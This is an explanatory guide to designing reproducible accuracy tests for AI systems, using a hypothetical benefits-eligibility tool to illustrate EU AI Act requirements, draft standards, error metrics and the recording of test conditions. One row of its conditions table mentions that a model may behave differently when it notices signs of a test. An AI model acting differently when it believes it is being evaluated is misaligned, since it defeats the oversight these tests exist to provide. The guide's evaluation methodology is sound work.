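# Reproducible testing of AI system accuracy: test conditions, acceptance ranges and foreseeable misuse

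## What a reproducible accuracy test is, and who asks for one

An accuracy test of an AI system measures how well the system does the task it was designed for. Testers give the system a set of inputs, compare each output with an answer they have reason to trust, and turn the comparisons into a number. The test is reproducible if a second team, working from the written description, can repeat it and reach the same verdict. Regulators and buyers need reproducible tests to check claims made by others. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

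### From test plan to verdict

A hypothetical software company sells a city's benefits office a tool built on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text. The tool reads a housing allowance application, including the attached payslips and tenancy agreement, and labels the applicant eligible or ineligible. A caseworker sees the result and then decides. Under EU law, the company is the provider because it places the system on the market under its own name, and the benefits office is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

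The company wants to print an accuracy figure in the manual. Before its testers run anything, they write a test plan that sets out what they will test, how, and what result will count as a pass. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines a test plan slightly more narrowly, as a written document in the provider's risk management file that gives the objectives of the test and the means and schedule for achieving them. The plan should also include the pass mark, because testers who have already seen a score of 91% will find it easy to argue that 90% was always the sensible requirement. An international network of government AI institutes recommends the same precaution, which it calls preregistration. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a team should document, review and approve its experiments, and even a draft of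 the results report, before it starts setting up the model for testing.

The testers then assemble 400 past applications, and experienced caseworkers decide the right answer to each. A test case is one application together with the rule for judging the tool's answer. A run is one pass of the tool over one case, and the same case can be run many times. The grader is the program, person or other model that judges the answer. Here a few lines of code are enough, because the grader only has to check whether the tool's answer, "eligible" or "not eligible", matches the caseworkers' recorded answer.

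Suppose the tool gets 372 of the 400 right. The proportion correct is 93%. Another 400 applications from the same office might have given 91% or 95%, and the standard error is the usual measure of how far such figures scatter. It equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number, a formula that also appears in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. When each score is simply right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion correct. So:

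standard error = √(0.93 × 0.07) / √400 = 0.255 / 20 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the testers would need 1,600 cases to halve it. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If forty of the applications came from tenants of one landlord who uses the same odd contract, the tool would probably get most of them right or most of them wrong, and the 400 cases would carry less information than 400 independent ones.

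A confidence bound turns the standard error into a cautious statement. For a lower 95% bound the testers subtract 1.645 standard errors, because a normal distribution has 5% of its mass beyond that distance on one side:

0.93 − 1.645 × 0.0128 ≈ 0.909.

They can then report a proportion correct of 93%, with a lower 95% confidence bound of 90.9%. The 95% describes the method. If the testers drew fresh samples again and again and computed a bound each time, about 95% of those bounds would lie below the true proportion. (The normal approximation is rough, and it gets worse with few cases or with scores close to 100%, so the plan should name the formula.)

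The acceptance range is the set of measured results that count as a pass. Suppose the plan had required the lower 95% bound on the tool's accuracy to be at least 90%. Then 372 correct answers would pass, but 364, or 91%, would fail because the lower bound would be about 88.6%. The choice of 90% depends on the harm that wrong answers do.

NIST distinguishes accuracy on a test's own items from "generalized" accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of items the test represents. The office decided these 400 applications long ago and wants to know how accurate the tool will be on next month's, so it has to account for sampling error in the 93%. If only these 400 mattered, there would be no sampling error, and the only uncertainty would come from the tool answering differently on different days.

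The next morning the same testers repeat the test with nothing changed, and the tool gets 369 right. Eight answers that were right are now wrong, and five that were wrong are now right, so thirteen applicants would have had a different answer on a different day. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same team repeats a test under the same conditions. The city's audit office then repeats the test from the written plan, using its own computers and its own account with the company that hosts the model, and the tool gets 351 right. That is under 88%, so the tool fails. The auditors discover that the company's testers had scanned the payslips at a higher resolution, which nobody had written down. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when a different team, with its own equipment, repeats the test from the written plan. This test had good repeatability but poor reproducibility,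 and more in-house repeats would not have exposed the problem.

The meanings above are close to those of measurement science, but some fields use these two words differently. In a 2019 report, the US National Academies used "reproducibility" to mean getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" to mean getting consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability in 2020. So when a paper's result is described as reproducible, this may mean only that anyone can download the code and get the same table.

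### Why the result is a rate

The benefits office also runs a program of the older kind, which calculates how much an eligible tenant receives. If the rule is rent minus 30% of income, a tenant with a rent of 800 and an income of 1,500 receives 350. The specification sets one right output for each input, so a single wrong answer, such as 351, shows a defect and is enough to send the program back. Once a programmer corrects the faulty line, that test keeps passing until someone changes the code.

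The way the language-model tool handles a payslip photographed at an angle comes from its training, not from a rule that someone wrote. When it gets an application wrong, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Rejecting it for one error would mean rejecting every system of its kind, and human caseworkers make errors too. Testers can instead measure how often it errs and on which applications. Correctness is then a rate over a population of inputs, so the result depends on which inputs the testers choose. A tool that is 93% accurate on last year's applications from salaried tenants may do far worse on applications from the self-employed.

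Unlike the allowance calculator, learned systems of this type can also produce different outputs from the same input. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary, for instance because the company running the model processes many customers' requests in batches. NAAIMES therefore recommends running each test question several times and reporting a standard error or an interval with every result.

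Ordinary programs can also behave erratically when their results depend on timing or on other machines, and much of what software testers know also applies to AI systems. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, catalogued as ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), applies an existing series of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems and bases the choice of test techniques on the risks of a given system. The European draft standard also takes its definition of a test plan from that series.

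CEN-CENELEC and NAAIMES use "test item" differently. CEN-CENELEC, again following the software series, uses it for the thing under test, such as a component or a whole system, while NAAIMES uses it for an individual question. "We evaluated 400 test items" could therefore mean 400 systems or components, or 400 questions, an ambiguity that using "test case" for the question avoids.

### What the EU AI Act requires

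The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024, contains the most detailed legal requirement for such tests. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including the evaluation of people's eligibility for essential public benefits by public authorities or on their behalf. The housing-allowance tool falls under this category. The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but a provider would struggle to show that any exemption covers a tool that gives a verdict on eligibility.

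Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces in full, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently in that respect throughout their lifecycle. It sets no figure, and a single figure would hardly work, because an error rate that is acceptable for sorting post would be unacceptable for stopping someone's rent support. On measurement, the article requires the Commission only to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, together with metrology and benchmarking bodies. Its firmest requirement is that the instructions for use declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it. The provider therefore chooses the metric and the level and publishes both, and the benefits office can hold the provider to them.

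Article 9, on risk management, is the part of the Act that most resembles a test protocol. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the term is most naturally read as a required rate that takes chance into account. The rule about the lower confidence bound fits that reading fairly well. A bare "at least 90% correct" fits less well, because it doesn't specify how to account for chance in a result such as 361 correct answers out of 400. "Prior defined" means that the provider must set the pass mark before it has the result.

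Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the testing procedures, the test data and their main characteristics, the metrics, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the person responsible. The provider must also document the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom it intends the system to be used.

That breakdown by group is difficult in practice because comparing error rates between ethnic groups, for example, requires knowing each person's ethnicity. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data in exceptional cases, to find and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to extend that permission to deployers, under the same strict conditions. The benefits office may therefore be able to run this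 part of the test itself.

None of the three provisions explicitly requires tests to be reproducible, but they support reproducibility indirectly. An authority that holds the metrics, the thresholds, a description of the data and signed logs has much of what it needs to repeat the test, and it can see what is missing if it cannot. NAAIMES notes that the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does explicitly require evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, along with internal and external validity. That code is voluntary and applies to companies that make the underlying models, so it might bind the supplier of the benefits tool's model but not the company that sells the tool.

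What a test has to cover depends on several definitions, which CEN-CENELEC reproduce from Article 3 of the Act with small changes of wording. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, the promotional and sales materials, and the technical documentation. If the manual limits the tool to typed forms in the national language but the brochure promises that it "handles any application", testing it on typed forms will not be enough. Performance is the ability of the system to achieve its intended purpose. CEN-CENELEC add in a note that the conditions of use during an evaluation can make a significant difference to the outcome.

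Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can result from reasonably expected human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It can be deliberate or accidental, and it includes the behaviour of every relevant type of user. Examples would be a caseworker who accepts the tool's answers without opening the files, or a colleague who tries it on disability claims. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use, so an accuracy test that assumes caseworkers always use the tool as intended covers only part of what the provider must evaluate.

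The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", a narrower term for one of several possible metrics. If 85% of applicants at the benefits office are eligible, a tool that answers "eligible" every time is correct 85% of the time without performing the task of assessing eligibility.

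The Digital Omnibus also moved the start date of the duties for Annex III uses, including the benefits tool, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI systems in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

### Where the standards stand

Standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in technical terms. According to the European Commission's FAQ page, the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write a harmonised standard at the Commission's request. The Commission reviews it and, if it reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that complies with the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities have to show that it breaks the law, rather than the provider having to show that it does not. Until the reference is published, the standard is advice with no special legal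 weight.

Work on the standards is late. The European Commission first requested them in May 2023, and in September 2024 the standards bodies reported significant delays. The Commission's new request, on 23 June 2025, set a deadline of 31 August 2025 for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. The standards missed that deadline too. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus list the late standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

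Two of the planned standards matter most for testing. One is the risk-management draft, prEN 18228, which went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. It has a clause on testing, with subclauses on the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. A separate subclause covers identifying reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to its cover, the draft is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. CEN-CENELEC require providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but do not specify acceptable levels themselves.

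Accuracy has its own document, prEN 18229-4, the fourth part of a "trustworthiness framework", and it is much further behind. The project entry at DIN, the German standards institute, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a start date of 4 August 2026. That is almost a year after the Commission's deadline and sixteen months before the duties for the benefits tool begin. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed project that supports standards experts, summarises the planned scope in its own *AI trustworthiness framework* as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market, in any sector. A standard for every sector is unlikely to specify what error rate is tolerable in benefits software. However, the Commission asked for metrics and tools specific to certain kinds of system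 "where justified", which leaves room for more specialised standards later.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, is the only finished document in the group. A provider can use it now to organise a test, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity, because it is an international specification without a reference in the Official Journal. The European Commission prefers to build on international standards where they match the Act. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, because that standard's goals and definitions differ from the Act's, and ordered a new standard instead.

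### Voluntary guidance

Guidance without legal force is available outside the EU, and to anyone in the EU who cannot wait. The January 2026 notice accompanied a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. A benchmark is a ready-made set of test questions with a scoring method. The draft covers defining objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI, and took comments until 31 March 2026. In early December 2026, the NIST news list showed no later version, but it included an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. Procurement is one way voluntary practices can become harder to ignore, because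 a supplier has more reason to follow them when a customer requires it.

The centre that issued the draft was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and before June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute. Its current NIST page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new wording matches a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Readers will find both names and two numbering schemes in use. The centre's newest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801, and its title uses "SI" where earlier titles used "AI".

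The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) issued guidance in July 2026 that builds on NIST AI 800-2. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the document as the network's first guidance on best practice. It is meant for third-party evaluators, who test systems they neither built nor bought.

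Both documents are useful to the benefits tool's testers, though less directly than the titles suggest. They concentrate on existing benchmarks, and the testers can't expect to find a public benchmark of this city's housing-allowance applications. NAAIMES expressly excludes building new evaluations, interpreting results and adversarial testing of safeguards, so the testers will need to look elsewhere for their test cases, their acceptance range and most of their misuse tests. The network also writes mainly about models, whereas the company sells a system that starts with a document scanner and ends with a caseworker. AISI points to a separate article on that problem by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which covers realistic test environments and representative data.

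Another NIST draft, NIST AI 200-2, comes closer to the testers' needs. It proposes the TEVV-Athlon framework, named after test, evaluation, verification and validation. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build evaluations around their own objectives, in place of one-size-fits-all tests. NIST (2026) accepted comments on it from 7 August to 6 October.

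## Turning the intended purpose into a claim and a metric

An evaluation built around the benefits office's objectives starts from the tool's intended purpose and has to end in something the testers can count. They can already count correct answers, but that count doesn't show whether 28 errors in 400 are families refused help with their rent or payments to people who do not qualify. NAAIMES advises evaluators to settle why they are testing and define exactly what they are measuring before they choose a metric. For a high-risk system, the natural way to get from the purpose to the metric is to ask what harm the system could do.

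### From purpose to claim

Suppose the intended purpose in the manual is to label applicants for the city's housing allowance as eligible or ineligible, to help a caseworker decide. The testers list the harms that could follow, with the probability and severity of each, because CEN-CENELEC treat these as the two components of risk. A family wrongly refused the allowance may fall behind on the rent and lose its home. A family that wrongly receives the allowance may have to pay it back, and the city loses whatever it cannot recover.

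Next the testers trace each harm to an error. The wrongful refusal happens when the tool labels an eligible applicant ineligible and the caseworker accepts the label. The metric should therefore be the share of eligible applicants whom the tool labels ineligible, because an eligible family wants to know its own chance of a refusal. Dividing these errors by all applications would make the figure look better whenever more ineligible people applied.

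The claim can now be "at most 2% of eligible applicants are told they are ineligible". For the test, "told" refers to the tool's label, as if caseworkers passed on every label unchanged. This overstates wrongful refusals if caseworkers catch some of the errors, and understates them if caseworkers overrule correct labels. The claim also needs a population and a period, such as complete applications that this office receives in 2028. A test could then refute this claim, but not a claim such as "the tool assesses eligibility reliably". If the tool labelled 30 of 340 eligible applicants in a fair sample as ineligible, the rate would be 8.8% and the company would have to withdraw the claim. How many wrongful refusals a sample may contain before the claim fails depends on the acceptance range.

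A tool that labelled everyone eligible would satisfy this refusal claim, so the company also needs a grant claim: "of ineligible applicants, at most 10% are told they are eligible". This limit is looser because the city can stop a payment and recover some of the money, but it can't easily restore a home that a family lost after being wrongly refused.

The official payment error rate of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food aid programme, covers only people who receive benefits. Auditors calculate how much the state overpaid or underpaid each household in a sample, add up these amounts and divide the sum by total benefits paid. Corinth (2026) explains in *Paying for Payment Errors* that differences of up to $58 a month count as zero if the household is eligible, and that the formula leaves out households the state wrongly turned away. Underpaying a household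 raises the rate more than overpaying it by the same amount, because an overpayment also increases the total that the errors are divided by.

The payment error rate now matters a great deal to states because, from fiscal year 2028, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62%, according to USDA (2026), the agriculture department. CBPP (2026), a think tank, says some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits. But Corinth shows that enrolling a household lowers a state's rate if the expected error, as a share of that household's benefit, is below the current rate, so states gain from enrolling people whose circumstances are easy to verify. Corinth found no link between the strength of states' incentives and the fall in their caseloads, although comparing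 states can't rule out an effect common to all of them. On either account, the people most at risk are eligible applicants with irregular incomes or missing papers, and the payment error rate doesn't measure whether they lost out.

SNAP has a separate measure for denials, the case and procedural error rate. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it also counts late or unclear notices and other procedural faults. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the national rate for 2024 as 43.81%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the households were eligible. The refusal claim for the benefits tool avoids this problem by counting only one kind of error.

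### What each metric counts and what it hides

The standard metrics are all calculated from four counts. If "eligible" is the positive answer, eligible applicants are true positives (TP) when labelled correctly and false negatives (FN) when not. Ineligible applicants are true negatives (TN) when labelled correctly and false positives (FP) when not. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) uses these counts to define proportion correct (which it calls accuracy), precision, recall, specificity and the F-score.

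Suppose the company has two versions of the tool and runs both on the 400 test applications, 340 from eligible people and 60 from ineligible people. The strict version wrongly refuses 22 applications and wrongly grants 6. The lenient version wrongly refuses 4 and wrongly grants 24. The last column shows the results for a tool that always answers "eligible".

| Metric | Formula | Strict | Lenient | Always "eligible" |
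|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | (TP + TN) / all cases | 93.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 98.1% | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 93.5% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| F-score (F1) | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 95.8% | 96.0% | 91.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 91.8% | 79.4% | 50.0% |

Proportion correct does not distinguish between kinds of error. Both versions score 93%, but the rate in the refusal claim (1 − recall) is 6.5% for the strict version and 1.2% for the lenient one. The rate in the grant claim (1 − specificity) is 10% for the strict version and 40% for the lenient one. Each version meets one limit and exceeds the other.

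Proportion correct also doesn't show who the errors affect. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that a developer can usually train many models with similar overall accuracy that disagree about individuals. They propose training such a set and calculating each person's conflict ratio, which is the share of models that give the minority answer. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In an artificial dataset where half the cases had a 50/50 outcome by design, models trained on identical data missed much of the conflict, while 200 models trained on resampled data revealed most of it. A low ratio does not prove that an answer is right, because all the models can make the same mistake. The benefits company would also struggle to apply the method as described,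 since it can't retrain its supplier's language model hundreds of times.

Precision is the share of "eligible" labels that are right, so it leaves out the families the tool refused. It also changes with the share of applicants who are eligible. A tool with 98% recall and 90% specificity, exactly at the limits of the two claims, has a precision of 98.2% in an office where 85% of applicants are eligible and 90.7% where half are. Recall leaves out wrongful grants, so the tool that always answers "eligible" gets 100%.

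The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it barely separates the two versions. True negatives do not appear in it, so the result depends on which answer the testers happen to call positive. If they choose "ineligible", the strict version drops from 95.8% to 79.4% and the lenient one from 96.0% to 72.0%, with no change in a single label. A more general form, Fβ, lets the testers favour recall or precision:

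Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

With β = 2, each wrongful refusal weighs four times as much as each wrongful grant in the denominator.

Balanced accuracy gives the eligible and ineligible groups equal weight, however many people are in each. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for computer vision, prEN 18281, requires this metric or another established correction when one class greatly outnumbers another and the usual metric is sensitive to the imbalance. For the benefits tool, balanced accuracy shifts weight toward the wrong type of error. One wrongful grant lowers specificity by 1/60 and one wrongful refusal lowers recall by 1/340, so a wrongful grant weighs 5.7 times as much as a wrongful refusal. This is why the strict version scores clearly higher on this metric.

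The area under the curve applies to systems that give each case a score and compare it with a cutoff. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, 1 − specificity, as the cutoff moves. The area under it has a simple meaning:

area = P(a random eligible applicant scores higher than a random ineligible one), with ties counting half.

The area under the curve covers every possible cutoff, so it does not show how the system performs at the one in use. If an update lowered every score by the same amount, the area would stay the same, but the tool would refuse more eligible people at the old cutoff.

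### The melanoma example

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses an app with a claimed "99.8% accuracy" in detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If 2 in 1,000 lesions are malignant, a model that always answers "benign" is right about 998 of them, which is also 99.8%. It finds no cancer, so its recall is 0, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Its precision is undefined because it never gives a positive answer, so the formula divides zero by zero.

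The 99.8% accuracy "in ruling out cancer" reported in the news headline behind the example may not be the proportion of lesions classified correctly. If it means that 99.8% of the lesions the app labels benign are benign, the model that labels every lesion benign does just as well in this population. If it means that the app detects 99.8% of melanomas, the figure is impressive, but a buyer would still need the false alarm rate.

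A more useful model might find 90% of melanomas and raise a false alarm on 5% of benign lesions. Its proportion correct would be only 95%, well below that of the model that finds nothing. Its ROC curve would look good, yet for every 1,000 lesions it would produce on average 1.8 correct alarms and 49.9 false ones, a precision of 3.5%. ISO/IEC note that a precision-recall curve suits unbalanced data better than a ROC curve. Whether finding nearly two melanomas justifies 50 needless referrals depends on the cost of a referral and the harm from a late diagnosis.

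### Can a risk analysis settle the value judgements?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that value judgements enter an accuracy test at four points, including the choice of metric and the weighting of errors. Choosing proportion correct as the metric implies that a missed melanoma and a false alarm are equally bad. A developer can multiply the penalty for a missed cancer by some factor, but choosing any factor means assuming that a death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial.

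The moral side of measurement is less obvious. A test set balanced by sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once needs a great deal of data. Developers often balance each property separately, and the set may then include too few black women, for instance, to reveal that the system fails them. The last choice is the threshold, such as whether the system should match the average dermatologist or the best one. That also depends on the system's role, since one that replaces specialist check-ups arguably has to perform better than one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

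A safety engineer might reply that this is ordinary risk analysis. CEN-CENELEC's risk-management draft already requires providers to identify hazards, estimate the risks and set objective criteria for accepting them. Once a provider has documented the probability and severity of each harm, most of the four choices should follow.

For the benefits tool, this reply works well for the choice of metric, since the harms led directly to the two error rates. It also works for most of the measurement, because whether the test applications resemble the office's real ones is a question of fact. Somebody still has to choose which groups get enough test cases for a separate estimate, but the AI Act narrows that choice by requiring accuracy figures for particular groups.

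On weighting, the reply works for the choice between the strict and lenient versions. If a wrongful grant does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does k units, the strict version does 22k + 6 units and the lenient version 4k + 24, so the lenient version is better whenever k is more than 1. The analysis only has to establish that refusing an eligible family is worse than paying an ineligible one, and few people at the office would dispute that. But a third version that wrongly refused 1 applicant and wrongly granted 42 would beat the lenient version only if k were more than 6. A risk analysis can measure how many refused families fall into arrears and how much overpaid money the city recovers, but it can't determine how many overpayments are as bad as one eviction.

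The threshold has the same problem. If 5,000 eligible people apply each year, a 2% limit allows the tool to wrongly refuse 100 of them. The analysis can produce that figure, but someone with the proper authority has to decide whether 100 wrongful refusals a year are acceptable.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could accept most of this, since they also want providers to document how they made these choices. The remaining dispute is over who should make them. They expect the European standards to leave the hard choices to providers, subject to later checks by the authorities. A software company would then decide how many eligible families a city may turn away, unless the city wrote its own limits into the contract.

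### One combined score or several separate ones

A regulator who saw only the F-scores of the two versions, 95.8% and 96.0%, could not tell that the strict one wrongly refuses more than five times as many people. If the company reports recall, specificity and the share of applicants who are eligible, the regulator can calculate the F-score, balanced accuracy or any other combination, with whatever weights it chooses. The regulator cannot work out the error rates from the F-score alone, because many different pairs of error rates give the same F-score.

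The Act requires accuracy figures for particular groups but has no explicit rule against merging metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the reasoning behind separate group figures may also apply to separate metrics. Separate figures are also more useful to the deployer. If the benefits office knows that wrongful refusals are the weak point, it can have a second caseworker check every "ineligible" label.

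Combined scores are still useful inside the company, where a developer may need to rank fifty candidate versions. Separate reporting still weights the metrics through the limits of 2% and 10%, but anyone can read those limits and object to them. The test plan should name every metric in advance, or the company could run a dozen and publish only the flattering ones.

### Free-text answers

Suppose the next version of the tool also drafts a reason for each refusal, such as "Your household income of 2,150 is above the limit of 2,000." Many wordings would be equally good, so there is no single right answer to compare the draft with. ISO's draft standard on evaluating language systems, ISO/IEC 23282, covers automated metrics and human evaluation protocols. Three approaches that measure different things suit the benefits tool.

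Exact match compares the output with a stored answer, character by character. It takes little computation and gives the same result every time on the same text. It works for labels, dates and amounts, provided the plan specifies which format differences to ignore. Otherwise, "2150" would not match "2,150". Testers sometimes loosen the rule and search for the right answer anywhere in the text, which is risky here because "not eligible" contains "eligible". For whole sentences, exact match mostly measures whether the tool used the same words as the caseworker.

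A rubric is a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. NAAIMES recommend developing it with experts in the field. For the refusal reason, 2 points might require the correct rule and the correct income figure, 1 point the correct rule with a wrong or missing figure, and 0 anything else. A person or another language model can apply the rubric, but the testers have to check a model's grades against human ones before relying on them. A rubric can be used to grade answers that are worded differently, but its total is another combined score. If all the other letters are perfect, an average of 1.6 could mean that 40% of the letters have a wrong or missing figure, or that 20% give an entirely wrong reason. Reporting how many letters fall at each level distinguishes these cases.

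The third approach requires the tool to cite the passage behind each statement, such as a line on a payslip or a paragraph of the housing rules. A program can check that the passage exists in the file, and a caseworker or a validated grader then checks that the passage supports the statement. This catches invented figures that a rubric might miss in a fluent letter. But it can miss omissions. For example, a letter can cite the March payslip correctly and still be wrong because the April one shows that the applicant lost the job.

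NAAIMES warn that automating the grading can push evaluators towards measuring what machines score easily instead of what they set out to measure. A wrong reason in a refusal letter could lead a family to appeal on the wrong grounds or not at all. The claim should therefore concern the reason itself: "at most 3% of refusal letters give a reason that the applicant's file or the housing rules contradict". Checking citations would provide much of the evidence, but a caseworker would have to read the whole file for at least a sample of the letters.

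## Fixing and recording the test conditions

The refusal claim sets a limit of 2%, but the testers must still decide the conditions under which the tool has to meet it. The audit office's result differed from the company's because of one unrecorded scanner setting. Test conditions are everything about the system, its inputs, its surroundings and its users that testers hold fixed or deliberately vary. The plan should also list the factors they can record but not control.

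### A conditions list for the benefits tool

The testers hold a condition fixed if the company controls it and will ship the tool that way. They deliberately vary a condition if it will vary in the benefits office and could change the tool's answers. They record any condition they can't control, so that a team that later gets a different result can check whether that condition was the cause.

| Condition | Why it matters | Entry for the benefits tool | Treatment |
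|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model may answer differently | The dated version number, never "latest" | Fixed |
| System prompt | These standing instructions affect how the model reads every file | The exact text in the product | Fixed |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Temperature affects how much answers scatter, and more reasoning usually improves them at a higher cost | Temperature 0, medium effort | Fixed |
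| Tools and retrieved documents | A changed housing rule can change the right answer | One version of the income calculator and a dated copy of the rules | Fixed |
| Token and time limits | The model may not get to the end of a long file | 60,000 tokens in, 2,000 out, 90 seconds | Fixed |
| Session memory | Earlier files can influence later answers | A new session for each application | Fixed |
| Content filters | A filter may block a legitimate file, such as a letter about domestic violence | On, as in the product | Fixed |
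| Grader version | A new matching rule can change the score when the tool has not changed | The version number of the comparison code | Fixed |
| Input type and quality | Blurred figures cause misreadings | Typed forms, office scans, phone photographs | Varied |
| Wording and layout | Applicants and employers don't follow one template | Payslips from three payroll programs, letters in applicants' own words | Varied |
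| People using the system | A caseworker can correct an error or add one | New and experienced caseworkers, in a separate study | Varied |
| Serving software and hardware | The same model can perform differently on another host | Name of the host, time of each run, any version code it returns | Recorded |
| Signs of a test | The model may behave differently if it notices them | Invented names, old dates, 400 files in one night | Recorded |

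(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Hosting companies often let customers request a model by a general name and later assign that name to a newer version. A dated version number avoids this problem, but it doesn't specify how the host runs the model. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. One reason is quantisation, which stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. Software bugs and shorter input limits can also degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from the overall score. NAAIMES advises testers to run a few cases first and compare the results with the developer's published ones. Nobody has published scores for this city's applications, so the company could keep twenty files for this check and run them before every test.

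A time limit needs a rule for counting files that the tool fails to label "eligible" or "ineligible" in time. If testers drop these files, a tool that times out on the longest and hardest applications will get a higher score. The cautious rule is to count each missing label as an error under both claims and to report how many there were.

Each condition the testers vary leaves fewer test cases for each combination. Three kinds of input, three payslip layouts and two lengths of file make 18 combinations, which leaves about 22 of the 400 applications for each. Around 19 of those 22 would come from eligible people. If the system wrongly refuses 2% of eligible people, the testers should expect 0.4 wrongful refusals among those 19, far too few to tell a 2% rate from a 6% rate. They should vary only the conditions they have reason to think matter, and test enough files under each.

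The testers can write the list into an ordinary template for software test documents, and ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) explains how.

### How much the prompt format moves scores

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details that shouldn't affect a prompt's meaning, such as capital letters, spacing and the colon after "Answer". For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and subtracted the accuracy under the worst format from the accuracy under the best. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Changing the format could also reverse which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the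 other led by at least 2 points under another format about 14% of the time.

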